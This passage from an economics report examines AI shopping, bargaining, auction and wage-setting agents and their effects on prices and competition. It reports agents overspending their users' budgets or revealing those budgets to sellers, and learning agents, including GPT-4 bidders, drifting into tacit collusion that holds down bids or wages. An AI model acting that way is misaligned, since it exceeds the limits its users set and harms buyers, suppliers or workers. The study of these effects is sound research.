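For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In one case, a person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. The $5.55 gap probably overstates how much worse Haiku bargains, because the two groups bought different things.

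People barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. A customer who can't tell that an agent bargains badly won't switch to a better one, so the agent's supplier has little reason to improve it.

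Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect. Sellers whose agents had this instruction received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had given in their interviews.

*Project Deal* provides good evidence that agents can close real trades, but little evidence about competition. Colleagues were selling things they no longer wanted, and most of the items were one of a kind. Someone who wanted a particular folding bike, for example, couldn't get a competing offer from another seller.

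### Who gains from a better agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes) and had nine models bargain over a sample of 50, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both agents were told the retail price. Only the seller was told the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer was told its budget. The table shows the average discount from the retail price in 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed.

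| Buyer | Seller | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

Zhu and colleagues report that buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more than buyers with DeepSeek-R1 did against the same seller, and that sellers with weak agents took in up to 14% less. These figures mostly reflect the homes in the sample, because the average payment was about $1.4 million. If every product counts equally, GPT-3.5's smaller discount means it paid about 3.3% more than DeepSeek-R1.

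The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Merchants therefore have more to gain from a better agent than shoppers do.

Some agents also overspent. Qwen2.5 7B went over its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail, often because they had revealed the budget and the seller had raised its offer to match.

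Discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of this difference is automatic, since a buyer that keeps to a low budget can only close a deal at a large discount. But agents with plenty of money also tended to accept any price within the budget, treating the spending limit more as an offer than as a safeguard for their users.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) compared sellers that opened at $520 and $550 and found that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices. Buyers paid less when they made the first offer. Smaller models sometimes reversed their own gains, as when a buyer cut its offer from $480 to $450 and then went back to $480 before agreeing.

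A seller can raise the final price by asking for more, even when the buyer haggles. In the folding bike sale, the Opus seller suggested $75, the Opus buyer offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. If the seller had suggested $85 and the buyer had still offered $55, splitting the difference would have made the price $70. Similarly, a shop that expects agents to negotiate 6.1% off could list its products for 6.5% more and lose nothing. An agent that haggles with a single shop can therefore win a discount every time without holding down what its user pays, so it also needs to know what other shops charge.

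### What newer models have changed

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in the first half of 2025. More recent tests suggest that stronger models give more weight to price and less to the order of a list, but that models still differ widely.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models make 3,600 choices between two or three rooms from 179 real New York hotels. Five small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first room listed 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the listings' contents, although some still leaned towards one position in the list.

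Kireyev then estimated how strongly each model weighed price. Let b be the weight on the logarithm of the price. If two rooms are otherwise evenly matched and cost p₁ and p₂, the fitted chance of choosing the first is

1 / [1 + (p₁/p₂)^b].

GPT-5.4 is the most price-sensitive model, with a b of 7.02, so a 10% discount raises a room's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 68%. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has a b of 0.40, so the same discount raises that chance only to 51%.

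In a market with many sellers, b plays the same role as e in the earlier pricing rule. Sellers facing only GPT-5.4 agents would charge about 17% over cost, whereas the Amazon-style experiment implied markups of 84% to 160%. Sellers facing only Qwen3 30B-A3B agents would keep raising prices until prices reached the users' budgets, because the rule has no solution when the weight is below 1. The comparison across experiments is rough because one covered hotels and the other household goods, and the prompts differed. The gap between the two models in the same experiment is better evidence that the choice of shopping agent affects what sellers can charge.

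On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. Some of Phi-4 Mini's extra spending went to better-reviewed hotels, because it gave more weight to reviews, but users may not value reviews as highly. At a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, its Mini version $222 and its Nano version $500. A supplier that moved users to a smaller model to save computing costs could unintentionally raise what they pay for hotels.

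Other work supports this. *Does Rank Still Matter?*, by Wadi and Ma, found in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models that agents searched more widely than human shoppers and that a low rank hurt a listing less. Agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking. A later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, still reports that a listing's position affects agents' choices, that the effect varies by model, and that sales could concentrate on a few sellers. *AgenticPay*, a benchmark for haggling that includes markets with many buyers and sellers, reports substantial performance gaps between current models.

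These studies varied the order of listings on a page, not the order in which offers arrived, so they don't show whether newer agents still buy from the first seller that answers. In the trading experiment by Struski and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was slow to accept any offer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would close a gap of about 50 cents to get a trade. But the first offer in a market still influenced the other side's opening offers, even though traders were free to name any price, and the effect was extreme for GPT-5.4. Agents may have become more patient while still letting the first offer set the price range.

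Thinking longer does not seem to be enough to make an agent compare offers well. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested the reverse of shopping, in which one seller agent chooses among several buyers. In one setting, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted an average of 3.8 buyers but sold to the one who valued the product most only 46.5% of the time. A model the researchers had trained to bargain did better while contacting an average of only 2.4, because it waited to agree until the best buyer had raised its offer. If shopping agents can learn to do the same, developers may be able to train them not to take the first offer.

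### What a seller gains by cutting its price

The two-seller example shows how such a fault affects prices. Each unit costs the seller 10, and 100 buyers will each pay up to 20. Suppose a share f of the buyers have agents that buy from whichever seller answers first, at any price up to 20, and each seller answers first half the time. The other buyers' agents compare both prices.

If both sellers charge 20, each earns 500. Suppose a fraction f of agents take the first offer without comparing prices. A seller that cuts its price to 19.99 wins every agent that compares, but only half of those that don't. It earns about 1,000 − 500f, which is 500 × (1 − f) more than before. If 80% of agents take the first offer, the seller gains about 100 from the cut, compared with about 500 if every agent compared prices.

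This seems to make a cartel safer, but first-offer agents also weaken retaliation. Whatever its rival charges, a seller can earn 500f by charging 20 to the agents it reaches first. Competing sellers would vary their prices unpredictably, and each would earn exactly that on average. With C = 500, D = 1,000 − 500f and N = 500f, the condition for colluding becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N) = 500(1 − f) / [1,000(1 − f)] = 0.5,

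for any f below 1. This is the same threshold as before. In this example, first-offer agents don't make a cartel any easier to keep together. They make it less necessary.

| Agents that take the first offer | Gain from a price cut | Profit per seller without collusion | Average price paid without collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 15 |
| 80% | 100 | 400 | 18 |
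| All | 0 | 500 | 20 |

The example is harsher on buyers than most real shopping, because the first-offer agents never haggle and will pay as much as their users would tolerate. A user who set a limit of 14 would pay no more than 14.

A developer could fix the problem by having the agent wait for a second quote before it pays, without making the model any better at bargaining. If every agent did this, the competitive price would fall back to 10. Two patient sellers could still collude at 20, but each would have to pass up a gain of 500 from undercutting the other.

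## Whether widespread delegation makes sellers compete harder

If developers fixed these faults and most consumers left their shopping to agents that check every shop before paying, a price cut would win far more customers than it does today. But sellers would adapt to the agents, and they could do so by no longer undercutting each other.

### The hope that better shoppers bring lower prices

In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) imagined a program that detects when a pet's food is running low, looks for the best deal and places the order. A person might reorder the same bag for years without comparing prices, which lets the shop charge them more. A program that compares prices before every order removes that advantage. Gal and Elkin-Koren expected such programs to make searching easier, help people avoid biased choices and give buyers more bargaining power. But they noted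 that the programs need access to consumers and data, and that a dominant program could shut out its rivals through bundling or exclusive contracts.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI agents. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't fit how much they use their phone, and phone companies profit from the mismatch. An agent could choose a contract based on the person's expected use. It could also bargain for longer than a person would, for example by starting many simultaneous negotiations in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. Sellers that offered better value would get more orders, so Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to invest more in what consumers want and less in persuading them.

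### Ways for sellers to blunt the comparison

Economists made a similar prediction about the internet, and it largely failed. Shahidi and colleagues note that price differences between online shops persisted, perhaps because people's time became more valuable as searching became faster. They warn that firms may respond to capable agents with more sophisticated ways of making prices hard to compare. For instance, a shop might advertise a low price and add a service fee at checkout, though an agent that always checks the final total could detect the fee.

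Prices are harder to compare when they differ from one shopper to the next. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describes a December 2025 test in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79 depending on the shopper. Instacart called its price tests limited and random, and ended them within two weeks of the report. If shops priced this way routinely, an agent could compare only the prices they had chosen for its own user. The agent might even help shops set those prices. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer how much a shopper would pay from the way the agent describes that person. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) expect that consumers' algorithms will not eliminate the harm done by sellers'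 algorithms, because of structural asymmetries between sellers and buyers.

Similar agents could also steer their users to the same few products. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who had shown that Q-learning programs can collude, later studied recommender systems in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*. These systems predict what each buyer will like from what other buyers chose. Calzolari's (2026) review of this research, *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, reports that prices in the simulated markets were 7% to 15% higher with recommendations than when buyers searched for themselves. Buyers' choices also became more alike, and a few products took more of the sales. The higher prices cost buyers more than they gained from better matches and less searching. Each buyer still had a reason to use the system, since one person's refusal would not bring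 prices down.

In this account, prices can rise without sellers colluding, because people will pay more for products they already like. When a system shows them those products, a seller that raises its price loses fewer customers. The result may not hold for an agent that looks for the cheapest acceptable product, as the more price-sensitive models in Kireyev's hotel test tended to do. What developers build their agents to optimise could therefore determine whether delegation raises or lowers prices, apart from any effect of collusion.

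### Two sellers when some buyers delegate

The earlier example with first-offer agents also covers partial delegation. Suppose a share s of the 100 buyers have agents that always find the lower price, while the others split evenly between the two sellers without comparing. Each seller then earns 500 per period by colluding at 20, 500(1 + s) by undercutting and 500(1 − s) by competing. A seller that undercuts therefore gains 500s once and loses 500s in every later period. Because both amounts are proportional to s, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, as before, however many buyers compare.

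Cabral, Schober and Woll (2019), in *Search and Equilibrium Prices*, use the same set-up, which goes back to the economist Hal Varian. Without collusion, sellers keep varying their prices between 20 and a floor that falls as more buyers compare. A buyer who never compares pays on average

10 + 10 × [(1 − s) / 2s] × ln[(1 + s) / (1 − s)],

and a buyer with an agent pays somewhat less.

| Buyers with agents | Each seller's gain from colluding | Buyers' total saving if sellers compete | Average competitive price with an agent | Average competitive price without one |
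|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 17.56 | 18.11 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 14.51 | 15.49 |
| 80% | 400 | 800 | 11.81 | 12.75 |

Delegation thus increases both what buyers gain from competition and what sellers gain from collusion. As long as the sellers compete, delegation also helps people who don't delegate, because a shop that cuts its price to attract agents cuts it for everyone. That benefit would disappear if sellers could recognise agents and quote them separate prices. Agents would then pay 10 and everyone else 20, while the sellers' profits stayed the same.

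### When collusion is worth the trouble

A shop that reprices daily easily meets a patience threshold of 0.5, so the gain from colluding may matter more than sellers' patience. Cabral and colleagues point out that collusion also has costs, because sellers have to settle on a price and risk fines, investigations and bad publicity. If this costs each seller c per period, colluding pays only when 500s is greater than c, where s is the share of buyers with agents. With c at 250, the average price falls from 20 to 15 as that share rises from zero to half. Above half, the sellers collude and the price jumps back to 20.

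The change is more gradual if the cost varies from market to market. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 500. The sellers then collude with probability s, and the average price buyers pay is

s × 20 + (1 − s) × (20 − 10s) = 20 − 10s + 10s².

This average falls to 17.50 when half of buyers delegate and returns to 20 when all of them do. If the cost could be as high as 1,000, the average would keep falling, to 15 at full delegation. If the cost were close to zero, the sellers would collude at almost any s, and delegation would hardly lower prices. Seller agents that reach high prices by themselves could make the cost that low, because managers would not have to meet and the law may not treat the result as an agreement. Buyers' gains from delegating therefore depend largely on how sellers delegate.

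Cabral and colleagues looked for the same U shape in diesel prices at filling stations in Dortmund in May 2015. They could not observe who compared prices, so they used the share of nearby residents aged 18 to 29, who are more likely to use price-comparison apps. Prices were lowest where that share was in the middle of its range, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimated price was about 2.5 cents a litre, or 5%. But the share of young residents ranged only from 11% to 16%. The German cartel office found that 39% of drivers under 30 had compared fuel prices online or with an app, against 14% of those over 60. Even if everyone else in Dortmund had been over 60, use of these tools would have differed between areas by little more than one percentage point. Such a small difference seems unlikely to have moved prices by 5%, and neighbourhoods with more young people may differ in other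 ways that affect what filling stations charge.

### Assumptions that would tip the result

The constant threshold depends on the two products being identical. *Transparency and Tacit Collusion in a Differentiated Market* (Schultz, 2002) finds that when products differ, better-informed buyers make collusion harder to sustain, and that this effect vanishes as the products become identical. *Customer-side transparency, elastic demand, and tacit collusion under differentiation* (Rasch and Herre, 2013) finds that better-informed buyers make collusion easier to sustain when products differ a lot and buyers purchase less as prices rise. The effect also depends on how the remaining buyers behave. In the example they never compare offers, but in the models in *Collusion with costly consumer search* (Petrikaite, 2016) they can search further at a cost. Informing more buyers then strengthens a cartel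 when few are informed and weakens it when many already are. If those models apply, the spread of shopping agents could make collusion easier at first and harder later.

The example also assumes that each seller sees a price cut at once. If a rival notices only with probability ρ, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + ρ), again regardless of the share of buyers with agents. Delegation can raise ρ even if rivals can't see each other's prices, because an undercut seller loses more customers. It goes from 50 customers to 40 when 20% of buyers have agents, which it might attribute to a slow week, but to 10 when 80% do. Data feeds that let sellers read each other's offers would speed up detection further.

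In *Collusion in Markets with Imperfect Price Information on Both Sides*, Schultz finds that, in two standard models of information, better informing both buyers and sellers favours competition if sellers are easier to inform than buyers. Posted prices online seem to fit that condition. Many shops already use software to track their rivals' prices, so shopping agents mainly add to what buyers know. Private quotes fit it less well, because sellers start out nearly as uninformed as buyers.

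Delegation could also let buyers compare more sellers. With n sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/n at every level of delegation, so an agent that compared ten shops instead of two would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. Sellers patient enough to meet that threshold could still collude, but all ten would have to settle on the same high price, and Keppo and colleagues' agents already struggled to do that with five sellers.

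An agent can do this only if shops let it in. On August 4, a US appeals court vacated the order that had barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's shop, reasoning that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Manchon reports that the court refused Amazon a rehearing in September and that the underlying case continues. An agent that searches a single platform can't compare sellers elsewhere, so between platforms its user is like the buyers in the example who never compare. Shahidi and colleagues call these platform-run agents "bowling-shoe" agents, after the rented shoes at bowling alleys, and contrast them with agents that users bring from site to site. LaMontagne quotes Shahidi in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* as saying that either kind could prevail and that the outcome will be hard to reverse "once defaults are set".

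### Agents that turn down a good deal

The agents in the example accept the lower of two prices even when both are 20. An agent that sometimes refused could also put pressure on a cartel or a monopoly. In *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption*, Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) work out when a buying algorithm should refuse a monopolist. In their example, the seller's cost and the product's value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller knows its cost but not the buyer's value, and it sets a price p.

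If the algorithm buys whenever the value exceeds the price, a seller with no costs charges 0.50. The best algorithm for the buyer is stricter at high prices. Between 0.25 and 0.50, it buys only when the value is at least 4p − 1, where p is the price, and it never buys above 0.50. At a price of 0.45, for example, it turns down a product worth 0.75 to the buyer. Below 0.25 it always buys, even when the product is worth less than the price. In response, the seller with no costs lowers its price to 0.25. Averaged over all possible seller costs, the buyer's expected gain doubles from 1/24 to 1/12 and the seller's profit halves from 1/12 to 1/24.

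If the seller's cost is common knowledge, the best algorithm refuses every price above that cost. Agents that did this in the two-seller example would make a cartel price of 20 unprofitable, because nobody with an agent would pay it. But refusing to buy lowers prices only if the seller loses enough sales. If just one shopper's agent rejects a dishwasher at $550, the shopper goes without it and the shop's posted price doesn't change. Users may also object to an agent that turns down things they want at prices they would gladly pay.

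Calzolari reports a test of a subtler tactic against sellers that do collude. One learning buyer faced two Q-learning sellers of the kind that had learned to keep prices high in the 2020 study. The buyer's demand for the first product was

q₁ = A − B × p₁ + C × p₂,

with a matching formula for the second. An ordinary buyer used the values of A, B and C that reflected its real preferences. The learning buyer could choose other values, but then had to buy whatever quantities they implied.

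Prices were significantly lower with the learning buyer, and more goods were sold. Total gains from trade rose by 10.8%, from 18.76% below the most efficient outcome to 9.99% below it. The buyer got most of the increase, and the sellers' profits did not fall.

The buyer's main tactic was to overstate A and B, which makes demand look larger and more sensitive to price. Suppose the true values are 20, 2 and 1. If both sellers charge 10, the buyer wants 10 units of each product, and if one seller cuts its price to 9, the buyer wants 12 of that seller's. With A at 25 and B at 2.5, it still buys 10 of each when both charge 10, but it buys 12.5 from a seller that cuts to 9. This makes undercutting more tempting. The sellers still collude, but they have to coordinate on a lower price, where they gain less by undercutting each other.

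This is the most direct evidence that a buyer's algorithm can counteract collusion among sellers, but that buyer had far more power than a household does. It made up the whole market, knew its user's preferences exactly, and faced simple programs instead of language models. A person who buys one dishwasher a decade can't reward a price cut by ordering more, but a company that supplies buying agents might be able to if its agents placed a large share of all orders and it pooled its users' demand. Gal and Elkin-Koren foresaw buyers' programs forming coalitions to get better terms. Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Can Consumers Roar Back?*, goes further, asking whether consumers' algorithms could form "cartels" to offset collusion among sellers' algorithms.

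## Whether purchasing and hiring agents coordinate against suppliers and workers

Competing companies or employers can form a buyer cartel against sellers of any size, coordinating to hold down the prices or wages they pay. Seller agents learn to avoid price wars because they reduce profit. Bidding wars reduce profit too, so an agent that bids for advertising space, buys parts or recruits staff might learn to coordinate with other buyers.

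### Two employers who stop outbidding each other

Suppose two employers in a town need the same kind of worker, and each worker brings in 30 an hour. At an hourly wage of w, 10 × (w − 18) people want the job, so 120 people would work at a wage of 30 and 60 at a wage of 24. If the employers compete, they bid the wage up to 30, because at any lower wage either could hire everyone by offering slightly more. If both hold the wage at 24, together they keep 6 an hour from each of 60 workers, or 360 an hour in total.

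Workers lose more than the employers gain. The 60 who stay lose 360 an hour together. The other 60 no longer find the job worth taking and lose 3 each on average, another 180. Each employer has the same incentive to cheat as the two sellers in the earlier example. An employer that offered 24.01 would hire all 60 workers and earn about 360 instead of 180, so the cartel again holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

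Lower wages don't necessarily lead to lower prices for customers. To hire a 61st worker, the employers would have to raise everyone's hourly wage to 24.10. This would add 30.10 to the hourly wage bill, slightly more than that worker brings in, so they have no reason to expand and sell more cheaply. Prager's *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets* (2025) points out that employing fewer people usually means producing less, which pushes prices up.

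Prager also notes that pay can fall without any loss of jobs if employers negotiate with each worker individually, and agents would make that easy. In the extreme case, all 120 people would work for the least they would accept. Workers would lose the entire 720 an hour that they gain from these jobs at a wage of 30. Output would be the same as under competition, so customers would still gain nothing.

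Human employers have colluded to hold wages down. Prager cites estimates that collusion cut wages by 6% at US technology companies in the mid-2000s, by 10% in Indian textile firms and by 6% to 17% in Belgian coal mines in the 19th century. The technology companies agreed not to recruit one another's staff, which is market division applied to workers. In the US government's first successful criminal prosecution for wage-fixing, text messages referred to a "mutual agreement" on hourly pay. Agents that learned to hold wages down without communicating would leave no such messages.

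### Language models in a first-price auction

The most direct evidence on language models as competing buyers comes from an auction experiment that Fish and colleagues ran alongside their pricing experiments. Two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The item was worth the same amount, v, to both agents. After each auction, each agent learned whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won.

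If the agents compete, both bid v and earn nothing. If both bid close to zero, each wins half the time and earns about 0.5v per auction. The agents had much the same instructions as in the pricing experiments, plus a reminder either that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids win more often. The researchers ran each prompt 12 times in March 2024.

| | Average profit per bidder | Implied average winning bid |
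|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0 | v |
| Reminder that higher bids win more often | 0.006v | 0.99v |
| Reminder that lower bids mean lower payments | 0.115v | 0.77v |
| Full collusion | About 0.5v | Close to 0 |

With the reminder about payments, the seller lost almost a quarter of the item's value, and the bidders got a little under a quarter of what a perfect cartel would have earned. A purchasing department could easily write such a reminder without intending collusion. But low bids under one prompt are weaker evidence than the pricing results, where both prompts raised prices. Fish and colleagues also didn't test how one bidder responds when the other suddenly bids more, and their 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2 covered only pricing.

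### Why simpler programs bid low

Fish and colleagues took their set-up from *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022), in which two Q-learning programs bid for an item worth 1. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In first-price auctions, the average bid fell to 0.24. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the other's bid, the programs learned to bid competitively.

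These programs kept only a running estimate of what each possible bid was worth, with no record of the rival's behaviour, so they had no strategy for punishing a higher bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz traced the low bids to how the programs adjust after one outbids the other. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it learns to lower that bid until it is just one step above its rival's. Meanwhile the loser tries other bids, and when the two programs next settle on equal bids, those bids tend to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so lowering its own bid saves nothing and bids are not pulled down.

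Telling the programs the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions competitive again. The programs could then calculate what every other bid would have earned, including their old low bid, which would now lose. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format. But GPT-4 agents had the same information and still bid low when the prompt mentioned lower payments, so a remedy that works for Q-learning may not work for language models.

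Later work casts doubt on how much the auction format matters. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023, revised March 2026) varied many features of simulated auctions at once. With Q-learning bidders who always valued the item equally, the format made almost no difference to revenue, while the number of bidders had an effect of about 11% of average revenue. With two other kinds of learning program, the number of bidders was again the feature that mattered most.

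Rawat also tested programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as much advertising software does. With these programs, first-price auctions raised more revenue than second-price ones. Such programs may bid low to make their money last, which can look just like collusion in the auction records. An investigator therefore has to know what limits each bidder faced before treating low bids as evidence of a cartel.

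### Programs that set wages

No published experiment seems to have had language-model agents compete for workers by setting wages. The closest evidence is a simulation in *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023). Two simulated employers posted tasks on a platform and learned what to pay through a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. The competitive wage was 19.6, and the wage that maximised the employers' joint profit was 5.2.

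The result depended on one technical setting, experience replay, which has the network learn in each period from a sample of past periods. Wages ended near 19.6 in the vast majority of 100 runs with experience replay, but close to 5.2 in most runs without it, when the network learned only from the latest period. An employer choosing between these settings would probably think about software performance and not realize that the choice could affect competition for workers.

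Hiding employers' wages from each other made little difference. In one version of the platform, each program based its offer only on its own previous wage, so it could not respond directly to a rival's higher offer. Retaliation is therefore unlikely to explain the low wages in that version. Adding employers did help workers, and with four or five employers, wages were close to the competitive level even without experience replay.

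When a platform deals with both workers and customers, collusion may also harm workers most. *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (2024) simulates ride-hailing platforms whose pricing programs learn to collude, and finds that this can hurt drivers more than other groups. Collusion was also more of a concern in markets that respond slowly. The model is highly simplified, and the paper explicitly avoids accusing any real platform.

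Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-Nuai (2026), in *What Happens When AI Sets Wages*, had eight language models set pay for 60,000 freelancer profiles. They studied how pay varied with age, gender and geography, and how the prompt affected it. This design can reveal discrimination, but a test for collusion would need rival employers bidding for the same freelancer.

### Rejecting the same people is different from agreeing on pay

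Employers that share a model can harm applicants without coordinating. Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same qualified applicant only 0.8% of the time. If they all use the same model (a monoculture) and it judges an applicant the same way for each job, all three reject the same 20% of qualified applicants, even though no employer gains from this or holds back from competing.

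Pay could rise or fall when employers share a hiring model. An applicant the model ranks highly may get three offers and use them to negotiate higher pay, while one ranked near the cut-off may get none.

A shared model could also lower pay directly by undervaluing the same worker for every employer, much as correlated predictions hurt consumers in Jo and colleagues' pricing model. If the shared model estimates that a worker worth 30 an hour is worth only 24, both employers may offer less than 24. This is a shared mistake, whereas an employer that coordinates on pay knows the worker is worth 30 and keeps its offer at 24 because it expects a higher one to start a bidding war.

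Researchers could distinguish collusion from a mistake by telling one employer's agent what the worker is worth. A mistaken agent should then raise its offer, while a colluding one should keep it low. The remedies also differ. Applicants rejected everywhere would benefit from a human review or from employers using different models, but neither remedy would stop employers that had learned not to outbid each other.

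### How far companies let agents negotiate

Most figures on purchasing agents come from firms that stand to gain from their wider use. Zycus, which sells purchasing software, reports that 82% of senior leaders want AI to negotiate for them but only 6% use it that way. SAP's *Agentic AI helps automate work cut costs in procurement* quotes a consultant whose European customers are starting to leave low-value purchases entirely to agents. Activant Capital, an investor, reports in *Agentic Procurement* that Pactum's software has negotiated directly with Walmart's suppliers for several years.

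*From Automation to Autonomy*, by the market research firm IBISWorld, reports that 47% of respondents use AI five days a week. But it describes tasks such as analysing spending and researching suppliers, and recommends using AI to support human judgment, so agents that negotiate and close deals alone still seem uncommon.

Buyers have little room to form a cartel in the small purchases that companies now hand over to AI agents, such as office supplies and landscaping. A landscaper has many possible customers, so two companies that held down their offers would probably lose the landscaper to a third. Collusion is a greater danger where a few large buyers take most of what suppliers produce. If two supermarket chains used the same negotiating service, it could take the lowest price a dairy had accepted from one and demand it for the other, which could amount to hub-and-spoke collusion.

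A variant of the metals auction by Agrawal and colleagues could test whether purchasing agents would form a cartel if they could talk. In the original, only the sellers could message one another. Researchers could let the five buyers do so instead and measure whether their bids fell, and by how much.

### When consumers pool their orders

Buyers who act together can also do good, particularly against a dominant seller. Suppose a product has only one seller, and each unit costs 10 to supply. One hundred people would pay up to 20 for a unit, and another 80 would pay up to 14. The seller would make a profit of 1,000 by charging 20 and 720 by charging 14, so it charges 20 and the other 80 people don't buy.

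Now suppose one company's shopping agents buy for all 180 people and refuse to pay more than 14. The seller accepts, because a profit of 720 is better than selling nothing. The first 100 people save 600 between them, the other 80 get the product, and the total gain to buyers and seller rises from 1,000 to 1,320. The group is pushing down a price that was too high to begin with, so it increases sales, whereas the employers' cartel reduced the number of jobs.

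Calzolari reports a simulation of such a bargain between a learning buyer and a learning seller. Each could misstate how much it was willing to trade at any given price, which in theory could leave them trading too little. Both did understate their willingness, but they still very often achieved the full possible gains from trade. In those cases the buyer got the larger share, though the split depended on which prices and quantities the simulation allowed.

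### Where the law draws the line

EU competition law bans agreements that fix "purchase or selling prices", so buyer cartels are illegal just as seller cartels are. The European Union's *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (2022) describes fines of €68 million on three recyclers that fixed what they paid for scrap car batteries, and €260 million on three buyers of the chemical ethylene. The ethylene buyers negotiated with suppliers separately but coordinated their tactics to push down a monthly reference price used in supply contracts. The European Commission bases fines in such cases on the value of purchases, which falls as a buyer cartel succeeds, so it increased the fines in both cases.

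A buying group that negotiates openly with suppliers on its members' behalf is usually lawful. Crowell & Moring's *Getting Ready For a Group Discount* says the Commission generally doesn't treat genuine joint negotiation as harmful by its nature. But in a buyer cartel, members deal with suppliers individually and coordinate how they do so, for instance by agreeing on a maximum price, according to Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023*. Exchanging sensitive information outside a genuine buying group can also amount to a cartel.

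CMS's *The new EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* lists a safe harbour for buying groups that hold no more than 15% of either the market where they buy or the market where they sell. It also advises groups to tell suppliers whom they represent and to put their arrangement in writing. The UK's guidance largely mirrors the EU's, according to Linklaters' *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance*.

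A company whose agents openly negotiate one discount for thousands of households would resemble a buying group. If two retailers' purchasing agents told each other the most they would pay before bargaining separately, the retailers would fit the description of a cartel. Agents that learn not to outbid each other fit neither description, and they pose the same problem for competition authorities as tacit collusion among sellers.

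## Whether machine-readable offers and commerce protocols help sellers coordinate

In most of the pricing experiments, researchers gave each agent a complete record of its rival's prices. Real sellers have to collect that record themselves. Commerce protocols could make this easier, because they put shops' prices into a form that software can read without clicking through web pages. But the protocols can also carry private quotes that rivals never see.

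### The main protocols in late 2026

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 under an open licence. It mainly handles checkout. ChatGPT sends a shop the list of items, and the shop replies with a total that includes tax, shipping and any discount. They repeat this whenever the user changes something. To pay, OpenAI passes the shop a token that is valid for one purchase up to a set amount. Any agent can use ACP, but merchants decide which agents to accept, according to the protocol's website. Eco reports that Instant Checkout, ChatGPT's first checkout built on ACP, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. Stripe lists a later version of the protocol, from April.

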